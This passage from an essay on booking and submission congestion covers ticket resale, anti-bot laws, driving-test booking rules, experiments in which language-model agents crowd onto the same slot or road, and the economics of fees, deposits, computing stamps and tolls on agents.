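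Auctions favour people with money, but so does resale. Suppose 100 front seats are sold at $145 each, and resellers get 40 while fans get 60. Using the average figures, the resellers make $5,440 and the 60 fans save $8,160 between them. If the performer auctions all 100 seats instead, the performer collects $12,900 more. Resellers lose their profit, and people who would have bought from them pay about as much as before. Most of the performer's gain comes from the fans who would have bought at $145.

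The American Economic Association's *Market design and live events* (2023), an interview with Budish, warns that consumers are unlikely to feel the benefits of ticket auctions. The case for an auction is stronger when resellers would otherwise get more of the tickets. If resellers would otherwise get 95 of 100 tickets, hardly any fans would lose a bargain because of the auction.

The objection seems decisive for passport appointments and hospital visits, which are provided so that income does not determine who gets them. Even for concerts, performers may prefer to combine pricing with a lottery. The Broadway show *Hamilton* sold some seats for $895 and 46 a night by lottery for $10 each, with no resale of the $10 tickets.

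Ticketmaster's auctions had largely disappeared by 2012. Bhave and Budish suggest that fans found fixed prices more convenient and disliked the idea of auctions. Sellers meanwhile learned to set fixed prices closer to what people would pay. The researchers also point out that Ticketmaster expanded into resale, where fees are about 20–25% of the full price. The company might profit more from taking a share of resale than from ending it. On a ticket that resells for $300, the fees are $60 to $75, on top of what the company earned on the first sale.

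### Names, refunds and limits on resale prices

Performers who want to keep prices low can put names on tickets. For her 2009 tour, Miley Cyrus tied each ticket to a credit card that the buyer had to show at the venue, so resellers could no longer buy tickets in bulk and look for customers later.

Named tickets cause trouble when their holders can't attend. As a warning about resale bans, Bhave and Budish cite the 2012 London Olympics, where large blocks of seats stayed empty because corporate sponsors did not use their tickets. An organiser that bans resale therefore needs to take tickets back and offer them to someone else.

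Refunds encourage people to return places early, but they also make it cheap to hold places speculatively. Suppose a reseller books 100 appointments and sells 30. With full refunds, the other 70 cost nothing. If each cancellation costs $20, the reseller pays $1,400 and has to earn about $47 more on each appointment it sells to cover the fees. Hakimov and colleagues expect resellers to respond by raising their prices, so a cancellation fee may not drive them out when demand is high. A modest deposit also can't make up for a system that still rewards speed.

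A cap on resale prices directly reduces resellers' profit. If a $145 ticket can resell for no more than $145, a reseller has nothing to gain from buying it, unless buyers pay extra in cash. The rule also has to account for platform fees, because a fan who falls ill and sells at face value gets back only $116 if the platform takes 20%.

None of these measures stops a company from charging customers for the use of its fast software and booking in their names:

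| Measure | Reseller who buys first and finds customers later | Service that races on a customer's behalf | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names on places, with cancellations reopening at once | Can cancel and rebook | Still worth paying for | Checks at the door |
| Names on places, with no transfer after booking | Loses the trade | Still worth paying for | Empty places unless people can return them |
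| Cap on resale price | Loses the profit if buyers don't pay extra in secret | Can charge for its service instead | Hard to enforce in private sales |
| Draw with names and one entry each | Loses the trade | Gives no advantage | Urgent cases can lose |
| Auction | Makes little profit on average | Gives little advantage | People with less money lose out |

### Laws against bots and resale

#### The United States

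The BOTS Act of 2016 makes it illegal to bypass the security measures that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces it. In October 2026, the FTC announced a suit against the ticket broker REPS & Company, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Sues Ticket Broker REPS & Company Over Illegal Ticket-Buying Tactics* (2026). The government accuses the company of using thousands of accounts or bots to buy more than 18 million tickets, and of making $120 million by reselling them, as WSOC-TV's *US government tries to crack down on alleged resale ticket schemes* (2026) reports.

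If the $120 million is profit, it comes to less than $7 a ticket. Even a small increase in the cost of each purchase could hurt a reseller with such a thin margin, while one selling the front seats that Bhave and Budish studied could absorb a much larger increase.

Other cases have been smaller. A Georgia broker agreed to pay $300,000 over claims that it had evaded purchase limits and bought millions of dollars' worth of tickets (Sicurella, 2026, *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica*). The FTC has also accused a Maryland broker of illegally buying and reselling hundreds of thousands of tickets, including thousands to Taylor Swift's Eras Tour (CBS News, *Thousands of tickets to Taylor Swift and other events illegally resold*).

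These cases show that the government is using the law, but not how much effect it has. If the claims against REPS are true, the law failed to deter at least one very large operation. A better measure would be the share of tickets that reappear for sale within a day of release, compared before and after a major penalty.

The FTC is also suing Ticketmaster, which it accuses of enabling resellers and profiting from them. A judge let the case proceed in September (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). Ticketmaster's owner, Live Nation, replied that the agency was distorting the law to punish the company for other people's abuse (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*). The outcome matters because a ticket seller knows far more than a regulator about which accounts are linked, but it may earn fees when those accounts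 resell tickets.

Some proposals target resale itself. In *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events*, Shearer (2026) argues for a ban on resale above face value and for limits on platform fees. He estimates that brokers and platforms add over $11 billion a year to what Americans pay for live events. A ban on bots alone would save much less, because that figure includes service charges on tickets that no bot bought. In July 2026, the governor of Massachusetts announced a bill to cap resale prices for concerts (Law360, *Mass. Anti-Scalping Bill Aims To Rein In Resale Ticket Costs*).

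New York has a separate law for restaurants, the Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act, which since February 2025 has forbidden outside services to list or sell a restaurant's reservations without its written agreement. The law targets the trade in reservations, so an agent that books a table for its owner should not break it. Restaurants could judge the law's effect by comparing no-shows and the number of their tables on resale sites before and after that date.

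#### Britain

British regulations from 2018 make it an offence to use software to buy more tickets than the seller allows, if the purpose is financial gain. That condition separates resellers from fans better than a ban on all automation would. In November 2025, the government announced a plan to outlaw resale above the original price plus unavoidable fees.

Driving tests give a more detailed example. Learners pay an official fee of £62 on weekdays, but long waits created a business in finding and reselling test dates. After a consultation that drew 102,224 responses, according to *Improving car driving test booking rules* (2025), the government introduced three changes in 2026. *Changes to driving test booking rules in 2026*, the official guidance, sets them out:

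| Rule | Before | Now | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to a booking | Six | Two | 31 March |
| Who may book and manage a test | Learner or instructor | Learner only | 12 May |
| Where a learner may move a test | Any centre | The three nearest centres, or back to the original one | 9 June |

The limit on moving tests makes it less useful to book an easy-to-get slot in a distant town and then move it. Learners can still swap tests, but both have to confirm by phone, which makes bulk trading harder.

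The rules leave some loopholes. *Changes to the driving test booking rules* (2026), from DVSA, the agency that runs the tests, confirms that learners only have to declare that they are who they say they are. Software that has a learner's details could make the same declaration. A learner who has used both changes can reset the limit by cancelling and booking again, and gets a full refund for cancelling with at least ten working days' notice. Cancelling means giving up a test date and racing for another, which deters someone booking by hand more than someone with a fast agent.

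Waiting times for driving tests have fallen, but probably not because of these rules. In *Driving test wait times finally dip below 20 weeks*, Jervis reports that waits had dropped below 20 weeks by October 2026 and attributes this to the roughly 2.16 million tests held over the previous year. That is about 8% more than in the year to March, when the number of tests rose 8.6%, according to DVSA's *End of the road for unofficial driving test booking services* (2026). The agency had hired more examiners and borrowed some from the military. DVSA describes the new rules as a matter of fairness and says overall waits may stay much the same.

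The rules should therefore be judged by whether learners still pay more than the official fee. DVSA could ask a random sample of people after their tests what they paid and whether someone else found the date for them. It could also count how often a cancelled slot is rebooked within a few seconds, and compare the months before and after May.

### What a person's own agent may do

DVSA bars third-party apps, bots and automated services from its booking system, even for a learner who uses one only for herself. She may lose online access or the booking if she breaks the rule. A friend may help if the learner is present and does as much as she can herself. The rule suits a system that rewards speed, because a friend does not check for cancellations every second. But it also prevents a learner who struggles with the website and has no friend to help her from using an agent.

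Some commercial platforms have been more welcoming to agents. When OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses websites, in January 2025, it named the restaurant platform OpenTable and the ticket resale site StubHub among the companies it was working with. Operator handed control back to the user for logins, payments and the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. This kept a person involved but made the agent slow in a race against a reseller's bot that didn't wait for a person.

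A platform that runs a draw has less reason to care whether a person or an agent fills in the form. It can let each verified person enter once, by any means, and ignore how quickly they do it. An agent can still help its owner by finding the page, comparing dates and remembering the deadline.

Late cancellations need a different arrangement, since a seven o'clock table canceled at six has to be filled before any evening draw. A restaurant could let people register in the morning for any table that opens up that night. When one does, the system draws a name from the list and gives that person ten minutes to accept before drawing another. Nobody's agent has to keep checking the page, and a diner who registers at nine has the same chance as one who registers at noon.

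## Testing whether agents crowd into the same choice

Congestion can occur even when nobody sends an extra submission. If each person's agent asks for one slot and most of the agents pick the same one, that slot overflows while others stay empty. This is especially likely when the agents use the same model and read the same page.

Suppose 50 people want one of two equally good slots, each with room for 25. If everyone flips a coin, the number in a slot typically misses 25 by about 3.5. If all 50 agents reason identically, it misses by 25. Most real cases fall somewhere in between, depending on ρ, the correlation between any two agents' choices. When N agents each pick a slot with probability p, a formula from Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, gives

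typical deviation = √(N·p·(1−p)·(1 + (N−1)·ρ))

With 50 people, a correlation of only 0.1 between their choices raises the standard deviation from 3.5 to 8.6. A bigger crowd doesn't help much. When people choose by coin flip, increasing the crowd from 50 to 500 reduces the deviation from about 7% of the crowd to 2%, but with a correlation of 0.1 it stays at 16 or 17%.

### How alike models choose

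In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and 301 Americans to name things such as a city or a colour. When the task rewarded giving a different answer from a partner, two people matched about 4% of the time, two copies of one model 27%, and two different models 9%. The models did respond to the reward, since copies matched 58% of the time when nothing depended on whether they matched. But match rates ranged from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma 3 27B. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

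Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* that two newer models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored well in two-player games that reward different choices, while several small downloadable models came close to the worst possible result. To limit costs, they tested larger groups only with the downloadable models, and most of those did worse in congestion games than the benchmark for players who choose independently. The good results in pairs may not carry over to a booking page, which has far more than two users.

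### Two roads and one warning

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave 50 agents the same commute for 60 days, with two identical roads to choose from. The journey time depended only on how many drivers took the same road:

minutes = 20 + 80 × (share of drivers on that road)

An even split takes everyone 60 minutes, and if each agent chose by coin flip, the average would be 60.8 minutes. Each agent was a separate call to GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning switched off. Each call included the rules, the agent's own journeys over the past five days and, in most conditions, a traffic message. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

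| Message each morning | What the agents did | Average journey |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nearly all changed roads every day | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's times on both roads | Swung between roads less sharply | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | Stayed fairly close to an even split | 64 minutes |
| The tip and a warning that many drivers might follow it | About 96% used the same road | 95 minutes |

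The warning was a single sentence. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched alone would need 26.4 minutes, saving about 69 minutes. Hardly any agents switched, and the crowding continued when the researchers extended the runs to 100 days.

#### Why the agents did not correct

The agents most likely avoided the empty road because the warning led them to expect a crowd there. Since they all used the same model and received the same message, nearly all of them stayed away. The road remained empty, so the next morning's message recommended it again with the same warning. In one run, 89% of the reasons agents gave mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, although a model's stated reason may not reflect how it decided.

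A lack of information explains only part of the problem. When the researchers added yesterday's times to the warning, agents could see that the other road had been much faster, but the average journey fell only to 86 minutes. Experience didn't help much either. In similar runs with 20 agents, the few that tried the empty road typically went back to the crowded one the next day.

The researchers had also told the agents to consider how other drivers might react, which may have encouraged this behaviour. But that instruction was the same in every condition, so it can't by itself explain the increase from 64 to 95 minutes.

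#### Who bears the cost when people share the roads

Groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes whether they saw yesterday's times or the tip and warning, as good as if they had chosen roads by coin flip. Some people usually followed the message and others usually avoided the recommended road, so their choices roughly balanced out. The comparison with agents is imperfect because people earned a bonus for short journeys and their instructions didn't ask them to anticipate other drivers.

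Ezaki and his co-authors then put people and agents on the same roads, again in groups of 20, with the tip and warning:

| Agents | People | Agents' average | People's average | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 | 10 | 67 minutes | 57 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 15 | 5 | 80 minutes | 44 minutes | 71 minutes |

People increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, but five people were too few to restore the balance. If 15 agents take one road and five people the other, the agents need 80 minutes and the people 40, close to what happened. If agents behaved this way for real users, the people who delegated would have the longer trips. A manager who looked only at the group average might miss this, since the groups with ten agents averaged 62 minutes, the same as groups of people.

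#### Whether newer models avoid the problem

The warning also pushed Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash away from the recommended road, but it added only about three and five minutes, respectively, to their average journeys. With the warning in place, turning on reasoning in GPT-5.4 mini cut the average journey to between 70 and 75 minutes.

More reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem, though. With reasoning off, GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, averaged 68 minutes with the tip and 78 with the warning. At its default reasoning setting, it crowded onto one road in all ten runs, averaging 92 minutes with the tip alone and 90 with the warning. A harmless message can therefore become harmful when users switch to a new model or the model's maker changes a default setting. These experiments did not include the most capable models available in late 2026.

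### Competing for too few places

In experiments by Mori and Johnson, three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to request a unit of a limited resource. With four agents and two units, the system overloaded when three or more agents made a request. If each agent decided by coin flip, this would happen in 31% of rounds. It happened in 54% of rounds with smaller models and 73% with larger ones (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released before 2026).

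The runs also differed in the personalities that the researchers assigned to agents and in how they added randomness, so model size may not explain the gap. With three agents and one unit, large models assigned a cautious personality caused overloads in 25% of rounds, compared with 89% for those assigned an optimistic one.

Frequent overload also doesn't prove that the agents' requests were correlated. Four agents that independently made a request three-quarters of the time would overload the system in 74% of rounds. Staggering their requests within a round wouldn't help, because there would still be too many.

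In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied seven agents built on very small, old models such as GPT-2. The models only predicted the next number in a series of past demand figures, and separate software turned that prediction into a probability of making a request. A population with varied models that also learned from results caused more overload than the simplest population when there were places for fewer than about half of the agents, but almost no overload when places were plentiful.

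Johnson concludes that seven electric cars sharing two chargers should run identical, cheap software. However, each agent in the simplest population flipped a coin weighted to match the capacity, without reacting to past demand. Identical models that learned from results did worst when places were scarce. The findings therefore support independent randomness more than they support identical software.

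### Ways to spread agents out

#### Random choice

A user loses nothing by choosing at random when the slots are equally good, but language models are poor at it. When Ballestero and colleagues had models list up to 100 answers and then pick one at random, copies of the same model still chose the same answer 12% of the time, down from 27%. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more variable, had no statistically clear effect. In the road game, raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 left the warning's effect almost unchanged.

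Ordinary code should therefore make the random choice. An operator can't control its customers' agents, but its website could randomly suggest to each visitor one of the slots that suit that visitor equally well. If one slot is clearly better, users are worse off accepting another, and their agents may ignore the suggestion.

Labels alone may not keep agents from making the same choice either. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents objects to divide between them. The agents repeatedly reached for the same object even when one was called the leader and the other the follower. They did much better when each worked out a division of the whole task and took the part that went with its role. Across the full set of tasks, this method succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 71.1% when agents tried to predict each other's moves. But these agents shared a goal,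 whereas agents booking for different diners may compete for the same seven o'clock table.

#### Varied models and messages

Mixing models reduces crowding most when the choice is arbitrary, as when Ballestero and colleagues asked for any city, and less when every model rates the same option best. *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, by the researchers behind the road game, simulated 50 agents hiring 20 haulage firms for 30 days. Agents built on GPT, Claude and Gemini all favoured the same firm on the first day, and mixing the three models had no clear effect on how concentrated the agents' choices were.

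Giving agents different messages can also reduce crowding. In road-game groups of 20 agents, the average journey took 65 minutes when five agents received the warning and the rest received yesterday's times, compared with 71 minutes when nobody received the warning and 95 when everyone did. About 70% of agents given yesterday's times chose the road that had been less crowded, but only about 4% of those given the warning did, so mixing the messages brought the groups close to an even split. The right mixture depends on the model, though, and an operator would have to justify giving customers different information.

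#### Showing how much capacity is left

The best evidence for a remedy comes from the freight simulation. Each haulage firm could carry only so much a day and raised its price when it had to turn work away. On the first day, between 14 and 37 of the 50 agents chose the same firm first, depending on the run. When the list also showed each firm's remaining capacity, the three most popular firms received 29% of recent first choices at the end of the month, instead of 46%. The shippers' average gain roughly doubled, and the combined gain of shippers and haulage firms also rose, because fewer loads went undelivered.

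Those results come from five runs with capacity displayed, all using GPT-5.4 mini, so other models may respond differently. GPT agents also spread out much more when each saw a random selection of ten or fewer firms instead of all 20, partly because their lists differed. Claude agents stayed spread out regardless of the list's length.

The simulation dealt with shippers one at a time, so each saw live figures for the capacity that earlier shippers had left. Old figures can do harm by sending everyone to the same spare capacity. In the road game, adding yesterday's travel times to the tip raised the average journey time from 64 to 80 minutes.

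Whether agents can see the current totals also affects whether staggered timing would work, which none of these experiments tested separately. Suppose 50 agents choose between the two slots in five batches of ten, and every agent in a batch picks the emptier slot. The totals go from 10–0 to 10–10, 20–10, 20–20 and finally 30–20, so one slot ends up five over an even split, compared with 25 over if all 50 had chosen it. If the agents couldn't see the totals, all 50 might still choose the same slot. Smaller batches would do better, but live totals also give agents a reason to keep checking the page, which can restart a race for speed.

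### A test before opening a booking system to agents

An operator can test for crowding on a private copy of its booking page. The test needs about 50 agents, each working in a separate session on a realistic customer request. The agents should use the models that customers are likely to use, at default settings. The instructions should not tell agents to think about other users unless the real page does. The operator should repeat the test at least 20 times and count each run as one result, because the choices of 50 similar agents are not 50 independent results.

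With two equally good slots, coin flips put between 18 and 32 people in each slot about 97% of the time. If several of the 20 runs fall outside that range, the agents are probably crowding. The operator should also check the average split, because agents that choose the same slot in every run produce no variation between runs.

Real slots are rarely equally attractive, so past customers' first choices make a better benchmark. The operator can draw 50 of those choices at random, count how many people would miss out, and repeat this many times. If six people miss out on average but 20 do when agents choose, crowding has added 14 failed bookings. Completed bookings are a poor substitute for first choices because they don't show who wanted a full slot and had to take another.

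The operator can then change one feature of the page at a time, such as live capacity figures, the length of the list or a notice that a slot is filling fast. It should also run several rounds in which agents see their earlier results. In the road game without a message, agents used both roads about equally over time but crowded onto one on most days, so a weekly total would have hidden the crowding.

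A final set of runs should mix agents with people and report failed bookings separately for each group. The operator should repeat the test whenever a popular model or its default settings change. If agents still crowd into the same slots when they can see live capacity, the operator can ask them for ranked choices and allocate the slots itself by lottery.

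## Charging for submissions

An agent can reduce the effort of making a submission to almost nothing, and a charge can replace that effort with a monetary cost. As the job example showed, a fee wastes less than an equivalent amount of effort, because somebody receives the money. But a charge favours people with money, and it gives whoever collects it a financial interest in how many people pay.

### Flat fees

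Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, has charged freelancers to apply for jobs since 2019. They pay with tokens called Connects, which cost 15 cents each. If each application takes ten Connects, ten applications cost $15 and 200 cost $300. Upwork keeps the money, so clients benefit only if they have fewer poor applications to read.

Laboratory evidence suggests that fees reduce volume. Sunder, Cronin and colleagues (2002), in *Markets for Attention*, ran two experiments on email postage and found that senders who had to pay sent fewer messages and chose them more carefully. A price per message reduced communication more than a fixed price for access, according to a summary of this research by Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*. This makes sense because a subscriber pays nothing extra for each message. A job board that sells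 unlimited applications for a monthly fee would do little to restrain somebody who sends 200.

Kraut, Sunder and colleagues, in *Pricing Electronic Mail to Solve the Problem of Spam*, also hoped that recipients would use the price of a message to judge its value, but recipients in the experiments did not treat postage as a sign of importance. Krishnan and Imas simulated a market that relied on prices to show how strongly each customer wanted a match. People may need a lot of experience with a price before they treat it as a signal, so a fee could reduce the number of submissions without helping anyone sort the rest.

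A flat fee also drives out the senders who gain least, and their messages may be more useful to the receiver than the ones that still get sent. Suppose each message costs $2. A former colleague who would gain $1 from passing on a job lead doesn't send it, even if it is worth $20 to the recipient, while a salesman who expects to make $50 sends his message even if it wastes $3 of the recipient's time. In a model with two kinds of sender, Loder and colleagues find that a flat tax helps only by driving out one kind entirely. The tax is worthwhile only if the misdirected messages it prevents would have done more harm than the welcome ones it also blocks would have done good.

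The interests of whoever collects the fee also matter. Yahoo and AOL planned to charge bulk emailers for direct access to inboxes, so the companies would have collected fees for messages that their users had to read. Marshall Van Alstyne, one of Loder's co-authors, told BU Today in *How to Kill Spam Dead in Its Tracks* that he expected less fraudulent email but more unsolicited advertising.

### Fees that rise with each submission

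A fee that rises with each submission can spare people who send only a few. Suppose a job board gives everyone ten free applications a month, then charges $1 for the eleventh, $2 for the twelfth and so on. Somebody who sends 20 pays $55, while somebody who sends 200 pays $18,145. A flat fee of $1 per application would cost them $20 and $200.

An application reveals more about a person's interest when they send only a few, as Weinberg and Zou's college example showed. This is a better argument for the higher price than the time employers spend reading. Reading time alone doesn't justify charging more, because the two-hundredth application takes no longer to read than the first.

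The board has to know that 200 applications came from one person, because if that person can spread them across 20 accounts, all 200 are free. Employers who advertise on different boards would also need a shared count of each person's applications. The people who pay the most include those who apply widely because nobody has hired them yet.

The AI conference IJCAI introduced a simple submission fee for 2026. Each paper costs $100, but the conference waives the fee if none of the paper's authors appears on another submission. The proceeds support its reviewers. For somebody who writes alone, one paper is free and two cost $200, because the second also makes the first chargeable. A student's only paper costs $100 if her supervisor is a coauthor and also appears on another submission. To measure the fee's effect, the organisers could compare how many authors submitted one, two or more papers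 in 2025 and 2026, and check whether papers no longer submitted to IJCAI went to conferences without a fee. The total number of submissions would be a poor measure, since AI research was growing anyway.

Payment rules don't necessarily stop a surge in submissions. Freelancer.com gives members who pay more a larger bidding allowance, yet applications per coding job there more than doubled after ChatGPT came out. A limit on each person's bids does little to keep out new applicants.

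The best evidence that a small charge can help comes from He and Magnac's *Application Costs and Congestion in Matching Markets* (2022). They ran an experiment in a real admissions market, where the same applicants ranked programmes under different application costs. A low cost reduced the number of applications that programmes had to screen without making the matches worse. This supports starting with a small charge, but the market used a central matching procedure, which most job boards lack. Applicants who used agents would also avoid any effort required to apply, but they would still have to pay a fee.

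### Refundable deposits

A deposit can charge careless senders more than careful ones without anyone having to know in advance which are which. The sender puts down $10, and the receiver reads the submission and either returns the money or keeps it. A careful sender who loses the deposit 5% of the time pays an average of $0.50 per submission, while a bulk sender who loses it 90% of the time pays an average of $9.

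These averages depend on the receiver reading everything. Suppose an employer reads only 69 of 1,000 applications, as in the earlier job example. The average cost then depends on what happens to the other 931 deposits:

| | Careful sender | Bulk sender |
|---|---|---|
| Employer reads everything | $0.50 | $9.00 |
| Employer reads 69 and returns unread deposits | $0.03 | $0.62 |
| Employer reads 69 and keeps unread deposits | $9.34 | $9.93 |

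Bulk senders risk little if the employer returns deposits on unread applications. If the employer keeps them, the deposit becomes a flat fee of nearly $10 for every applicant. A deposit therefore works best when it deters enough people that the employer can read every application it still receives.

#### Why a receiver might reject good messages

Suppose 100 careful people each pay a $10 deposit to write to a consultant in a month, and each expects to gain $4 from the message. If she returns deposits fairly, she keeps about $50 in total and they continue to write. If she keeps every deposit, she makes $1,000, but people who know this stop writing because they would lose more than the message is worth to them. She can keep collecting if newcomers can't see how she treated earlier senders. A fraudster could collect $10,000 from 1,000 applicants by advertising a job that doesn't exist.

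Loder and colleagues study this kind of deposit, which they call an attention bond. The recipient chooses its size, and only strangers have to post it. They derive two different answers to the question of how large it should be. If messages vary evenly in value and the recipient always keeps the bond, the best amount for society equals the recipient's average loss from a message. The best amount for the recipient is

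½ × (the keenest sender's gain + the recipient's average loss)

Suppose senders' gains range evenly from nothing to $10, and the average message costs the recipient $1 more in time than it is worth to her. Their formulas then give these results, averaged over all the messages that people would send for free:

| Bond | Messages sent | Senders' gain | Recipient's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
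| None | 100% | $5.00 | −$1.00 | $4.00 |
| $1.00, best for society | 90% | $4.05 | $0.00 | $4.05 |
| $5.50, best for the recipient | 45% | $1.01 | $2.03 | $3.04 |

The recipient would choose $5.50, and the total would be lower than with no bond. Letting her set the price does less harm when messages are worse. If the average message cost her $5 instead of $1, she would charge $7.50 and the total would rise from zero to about $0.94.

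Loder and colleagues give several reasons why a recipient might return a bond even though she could keep it. Returning it shows the sender that the recipient wants to stay in touch. A reputation for returning bonds attracts people who would otherwise not risk writing. Recipients may have to compete for senders, and people who write to each other regularly can save trouble by dropping the charge. These reasons seem weakest where crowding is worst. An employer with 1,000 applicants doesn't need to attract more and will never hear from most of them again.

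Reputation could still work if a platform published each receiver's refund rate. A more direct remedy, which Loder and colleagues also consider, is to send forfeited deposits to a charity or the government. The receiver then gains nothing by rejecting a good message. But she may take less care over the decision, so a sender needs a way to appeal.

#### LinkedIn's message credits

LinkedIn already uses something like a deposit. Paying members receive monthly credits for messaging people they aren't connected to, and since 2015 LinkedIn has returned a credit when the recipient responds within 90 days. Before then, it returned credits for unanswered messages, which made unwanted messages free.

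Under LinkedIn's rule, the recipient gets no money and so has no financial reason to turn away a good message. But the sender gets a refund even for a polite refusal, and loses the credit if the recipient doesn't reply, however careful the message was. The reward for writing well is also modest unless most people reply. With 50 credits, a sender with a 4% response rate can write to about 52 people, and one with a 60% rate can write to 125. LinkedIn could measure the rule's effect by varying the refund at random and comparing how many messages people send and how many recipients welcome them.

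#### The cost of moving the money

In *Attention Bonds* (2008), on the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, John Levine objected that money would attract new frauds, such as tricking people into writing and then keeping their bonds. He added that a two-dollar bond could be a large part of a week's spending money for someone at an internet café in Ghana or Nepal, who might not have a bank account to pay it from. Levine estimated that attaching a bond to even one email in a hundred would create about a thousand times as many transactions as PayPal handled at the time.

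A single job board can handle the number of transactions more easily, because it can keep balances in its own accounts and settle them monthly. But somebody who sends 50 applications with $10 deposits still needs $500, even if she gets nearly all of it back.

Lim (2008) warned in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam* that hijacked computers might make bonds unworkable. Agents with access to their owners' money create a similar danger, because someone who hijacks an agent could post deposits at the owner's expense. A spending limit would cap the loss.

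### Computing tasks as stamps

A channel can also require computer time from senders. Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed this after one of them came back from a short holiday to 241 messages. The sender's computer has to solve a puzzle for each message, which might take ten seconds, while the recipient's computer can check the answer in a hundredth of a second. The puzzle depends on the message, the recipient and the time, so a spammer can't reuse one answer for a million people.

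One of their puzzles is to find a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by a large prime. If the prime were 23 and the remainder 2, 5 would be an answer, because its square, 25, is 2 more than 23. Finding an answer takes roughly a thousand multiplications if the prime has about 300 digits, while checking it takes one.

The stamp wastes resources, much as a tedious form does, because nobody receives anything when a computer solves a puzzle. Under Dwork and Naor's scheme, people could exempt their regular correspondents, and bulk senders could pay for a mathematical shortcut. The operators could choose to pass that money on to recipients.

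#### Laurie and Clayton's objection

It is hard to choose a puzzle that stops spammers but not everyone else. In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) estimated that a spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to run and that the spammer would want another $1 a day in profit. Advertisers had once paid a tenth of a cent per message, so a spammer at that rate would need to send 2,000 messages a day to bring in $2. A puzzle that took 43 seconds per message would limit each machine to that number.

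An ordinary computer sent about 60 messages a day, excluding mailing lists, so there seemed to be a wide gap between ordinary use and spam. But spammers would buy faster machines. In *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, Dwork, Goldberg and Naor designed puzzles that depend on memory speed, which varies less between machines than processor speed. Even so, the fastest machines solved them about four times as quickly as the slowest, so spammers could send only about eight times as much as an ordinary user needed to.

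Spammers could also steal computer time. If they controlled a million hijacked machines, keeping spam down to 1% of genuine email would require a puzzle of nearly six minutes for each message, which would limit each machine to 250 messages a day. Laurie and Clayton compared their limits with the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The daily limits would have affected at most 1.6% of them. But people tend to switch on a computer and send several emails at once, and between 5% and 13% exceeded the equivalent hourly limits.

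According to CircleID's *Another Try at Proof-of-Work e-Postage*, Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines made the idea unusable. The article also describes a reply by Liu and Camp, who would give harder puzzles to computers with a poor reputation or none. This spares established senders, but it can't distinguish a newcomer with a genuine message from a spammer with a new machine. Clayton still opposed the idea in 2018, arguing in a message quoted in *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain* (Horsfall, 2018) that spammers still had more computers than everyone else, so stamps would only remove the least profitable spam.

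#### Whether cheap computing makes the objection stronger

Cheaper computing strengthens the objection, but a bigger problem is that many submissions are worth far more than spam. At Laurie and Clayton's price of $1 a day, 43 seconds of computing costs a twentieth of a cent, so a job seeker could stamp 200 applications for ten cents. The right fee in the earlier job example was about $16.86 per application, which would pay for nearly 17 days of computing.

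If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the puzzle must require ten times as much computation to cost the same. Someone renting the newest machines then pays no more than before, but someone with an old phone waits ten times as long. Puzzles may still deter submissions that are individually worth almost nothing, but not job applications or compensation claims.

### Tolls on agents

Some website owners want to charge agents and leave human visitors alone. Hasan (2025), in *AI Agents and the Attention Lemons Problem in Two-Sided Ad Markets*, provides a theory for sites that live on advertising. Advertisers pay for people's attention, and an agent that reads a page for its user doesn't look at the advertisements. If advertisers can't tell which visits come from agents, they pay a blended price for all of them:

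price per visit = value of a human visit × (1 − agents' share of visits)

Hasan calls this an "attention lemons" problem, after the economic theory that buyers who can't tell which used cars are bad ("lemons") will pay less for all of them. Each person who sends an agent saves some effort but slightly lowers what every site earns.

The corrective fee equals the advertising value that disappears with a human visit, minus the profit that the agent's maker earns from replacing it. Suppose a human visit is worth 2 cents to advertisers and the agent's maker earns 1 cent per visit. Using an agent saves each person 5 cents' worth of effort, but setting it up and trusting it costs people anything from nothing to 10 cents, spread evenly. The right fee is then 1 cent. In cents per visit, Hasan's formulas give:

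| | Visits by agents | Users' gain | Sites' revenue from advertising | Agent makers' profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0% | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Agents, no fee | 50% | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.75 |
| Agents, 1-cent fee | 40% | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 2.80 |

As in the job example, the total excludes the fee itself. With these numbers, agents halve the sites' revenue but still leave society better off than without them, and the fee adds only a small further gain. Hasan shows that if agents' share of visits keeps growing, it can reach a point where no site covers its costs, assuming that none could survive on tolls alone.

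The size of the fee depends on counting advertising revenue as a gain to society. If an advertisement only moves a customer from one shop to its rival, society loses less without it than the advertiser would have paid, and the fee should be lower. The model also assumes that each agent's visit replaces one human visit, so it leaves out agents that visit far more often than a person would.

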